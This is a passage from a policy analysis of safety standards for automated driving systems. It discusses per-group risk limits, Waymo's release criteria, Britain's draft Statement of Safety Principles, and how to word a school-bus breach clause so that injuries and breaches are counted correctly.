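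Someone who judges by outcome can answer that 450 fewer people are hurt, and that keeping the vehicle off the road means accepting those injuries. Those injuries matter, but the pedestrians carry the extra risk without getting a ride, and the developer can often reduce it by changing the software. Waymo's figures suggest that a separate limit for each group is achievable. The Department for Transport quotes the company's claims that its vehicles have 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

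A reasonable rule is to cap each group's risk at the human rate and apply stricter limits to the total. Each group needs its own set of nested thresholds, and the assessor must count an encounter under every group it affects. Suppose an ADS lightly hits a pedestrian, then swerves and seriously injures a cyclist. If the assessor counts the encounter only under the person worst hurt, the pedestrian count omits it. A vehicle just over its pedestrian limit could then pass because it had also hit a cyclist.

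Each group's limit is lower than the total limit, so it takes longer to test. An early fleet may be able to show only that it meets the total limit, while the assessor watches the group counts for signs of a shift.

### Two ways to combine conduct and outcomes

Myers and Saigol combine rate limits with prescriptive rules. The rules cover traffic law as well as collisions that the ADS causes while others behave reasonably, so passing a stopped school bus in simulation, even on a quiet street, would fail the whole system.

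On public roads, failing a whole fleet over one breach is probably too strict. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times each week. At 3,000 encounters a week, cars that respond correctly 99.9% of the time would still wrongly pass three buses a week. A regulator could keep the prescriptive rule for simulated tests, where engineers can fix a fault before anyone is exposed to it, and set a very low maximum failure rate per encounter for public roads.

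Waymo combines more kinds of evidence, but its rules are less fixed. Favarò and colleagues describe twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a new release is ready. They call choosing between aggregate outcomes and conduct in single events a "false choice" and argue that a developer needs both. Five of the criteria bear directly on the school-bus cases or on harm to particular road users.

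| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with an adjusted human benchmark |
| Rule compliance | Scores in groups of test scenarios, and breaches per mile or successes per encounter for priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, gathered from all the criteria |
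| High severity | Performance in foreseeable situations that could cause severe injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, including delays to others |

The other seven cover system safety, cybersecurity, checks on requirements, collision-avoidance tests, software bugs rated by their worst plausible harm, risk management, and monitoring on the road.

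No criterion outranks another. For each one, a specialist reports the results against a target set beforehand. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator rarely amounts to unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked releases in the past. They publish no targets because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

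This suits a developer, who can respond to doubts by releasing software gradually, limiting its mileage or keeping it out of certain areas. A regulator needs something firmer, because if Waymo can judge that good collision results make up for poor rule compliance, an outsider can't tell how many stopped buses a car may pass before Waymo would hold back a release. The regulator should require the vehicle to meet both kinds of limit.

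### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's draft Statement of Safety Principles gives priority to how vehicles drive and leaves outcomes mainly to later monitoring. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write the statement so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that road safety improves overall. The draft uses the careful and competent driver as its standard. The Department for Transport considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

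The draft has ten principles:

1. Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to road and weather conditions, with safe margins.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk.
8. Interact safely with emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
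10. Take account of the place where the vehicle will operate.

The tenth principle also covers comparisons with human drivers. The data should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

The Department for Transport considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision rates vary between kinds of road. Police records are also incomplete, and some forces have had problems with their data. In workshops held for the department, members of the public described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. Some respondents to the call for evidence disagreed and wanted assessments to focus on measurable outcomes, according to the department's summary.

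The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers and will improve road safety overall. But a vehicle could give way correctly, signal and keep to speed limits in every test, yet have a rare fault that kills people. The Act partly covers this by requiring the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year, but the draft adds no severity thresholds for that assessment.

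The principles are also less rigid than prescriptive rules. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely and autonomously, so one breach of traffic law wouldn't automatically rule a vehicle out. The industry body techUK supports basing the principles on behaviour rather than numerical targets. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, it asks the government to apply them flexibly and in context, and to provide more guidance.

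The wording on harm to particular groups needs the most work. The department says that overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group's safety, but its draft principle only covers a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. A vehicle that raised cyclists' risk by 5% and halved everyone else's would break the first version, but perhaps not the second. Clinch and Chamberlayne, writing for their law firm in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, think that telling vehicles to be "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard.

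The ten principles are still a proposal. The consultation on them opened on 17 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), and closed on 9 September. The department has yet to analyse the responses, and techUK notes that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

### Adding a type criterion safely

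Suppose a drafter adds this clause to the earlier limits of 100 margin violations or worse, 10 contacts or worse and 1 serious injury per million hours:

> The ADS may pass a stopped school bus in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters. This limit covers only passes without contact; contacts count under the collision limits.

Suppose a fleet drives a million hours and encounters 100,000 stopped school buses. For that many encounters, the limit allows it to pass 10 buses without contact. If it passes 11 without hitting anyone, it fails. If it had seriously injured a child in one of those 11 encounters, it would have only 10 passings without contact, and the injury would count once toward the limit on contact or worse and once toward the limit on serious injuries. With few other events, the fleet would meet every limit.

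Three rules prevent this.

A criterion for a particular type of failure should be an extra condition. The vehicle must meet it as well as every severity threshold, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

**The criterion must also count collisions.** Otherwise, an encounter that would have counted as a breach would drop out of the count if it ended in a collision. The clause must omit "without contact" and also cover failing to stop. A car that hits a child in front of the bus and stops there has never passed the bus, so a clause that covers only passing would miss it.

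A separate criterion should never replace a severity threshold. A breach that injures someone also counts at every threshold it reaches. If the assessor moved it from the injury count to the school-bus count, the injury count would be too low.

With these rules, the clause becomes:

> As well as meeting every severity limit, the ADS must commit no more than 1 breach per 10,000 encounters in which the law requires it to stop for a school bus. A breach occurs if the ADS does not stop as required, moves off before the bus's signals end, or strikes a person, vehicle or object before stopping. A breach counts regardless of what happens next or who advised the vehicle. Any harm also counts under the severity limits.

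The table applies both versions to five encounters. The last column lists the severity limits under which each encounter counts.

| Encounter | First clause | Revised clause | Severity limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car slows, then passes the bus with nobody near | Breach | Breach | None |
| Car stops, then passes after wrong advice from a remote assistant | Breach | Breach | None |
| Car passes the bus and seriously injures a child | No breach | Breach | All three |
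| Car lightly hits a child and stops before reaching the bus | No breach | Breach | Margin violations, contacts |
| Another driver hits the car while it waits for the bus | No breach | No breach | Margin violations, contacts |

The second row covers a case in which nobody is near the car when it passes. In the last encounter, the ADS obeys the school-bus law, but the crash stays in the collision counts because they include crashes that other people cause.

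Exceptions need the same care. A police officer may wave the car past the bus, or the car may have to move to avoid a lorry that is about to hit it. The assessor should judge an exception on what was happening before the car moved, not on how the encounter ended. Otherwise a developer could argue that passing the bus was justified because nobody was hurt.

The assessor should also count only buses for which the car had to stop. If the count included buses on the far side of a divided road where the law lets traffic continue, a developer could lower its breach rate by driving more on such roads. Cameras on the buses can be used to check the developer's logs, as they were in Austin.

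This clause is much quicker to test than a limit on injuries to children. About 30,000 encounters without a breach would show with 95% confidence that an ADS commits no more than 1 breach in 10,000 encounters. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks.

A regulator can match its response to the failure. If a fleet breaks this limit but meets all the others, the regulator could keep its cars away from school-bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times until the developer fixes the fault. Before lifting the restriction, the regulator should require a new run of encounters with the updated software, since the November 2025 update didn't end the incidents.
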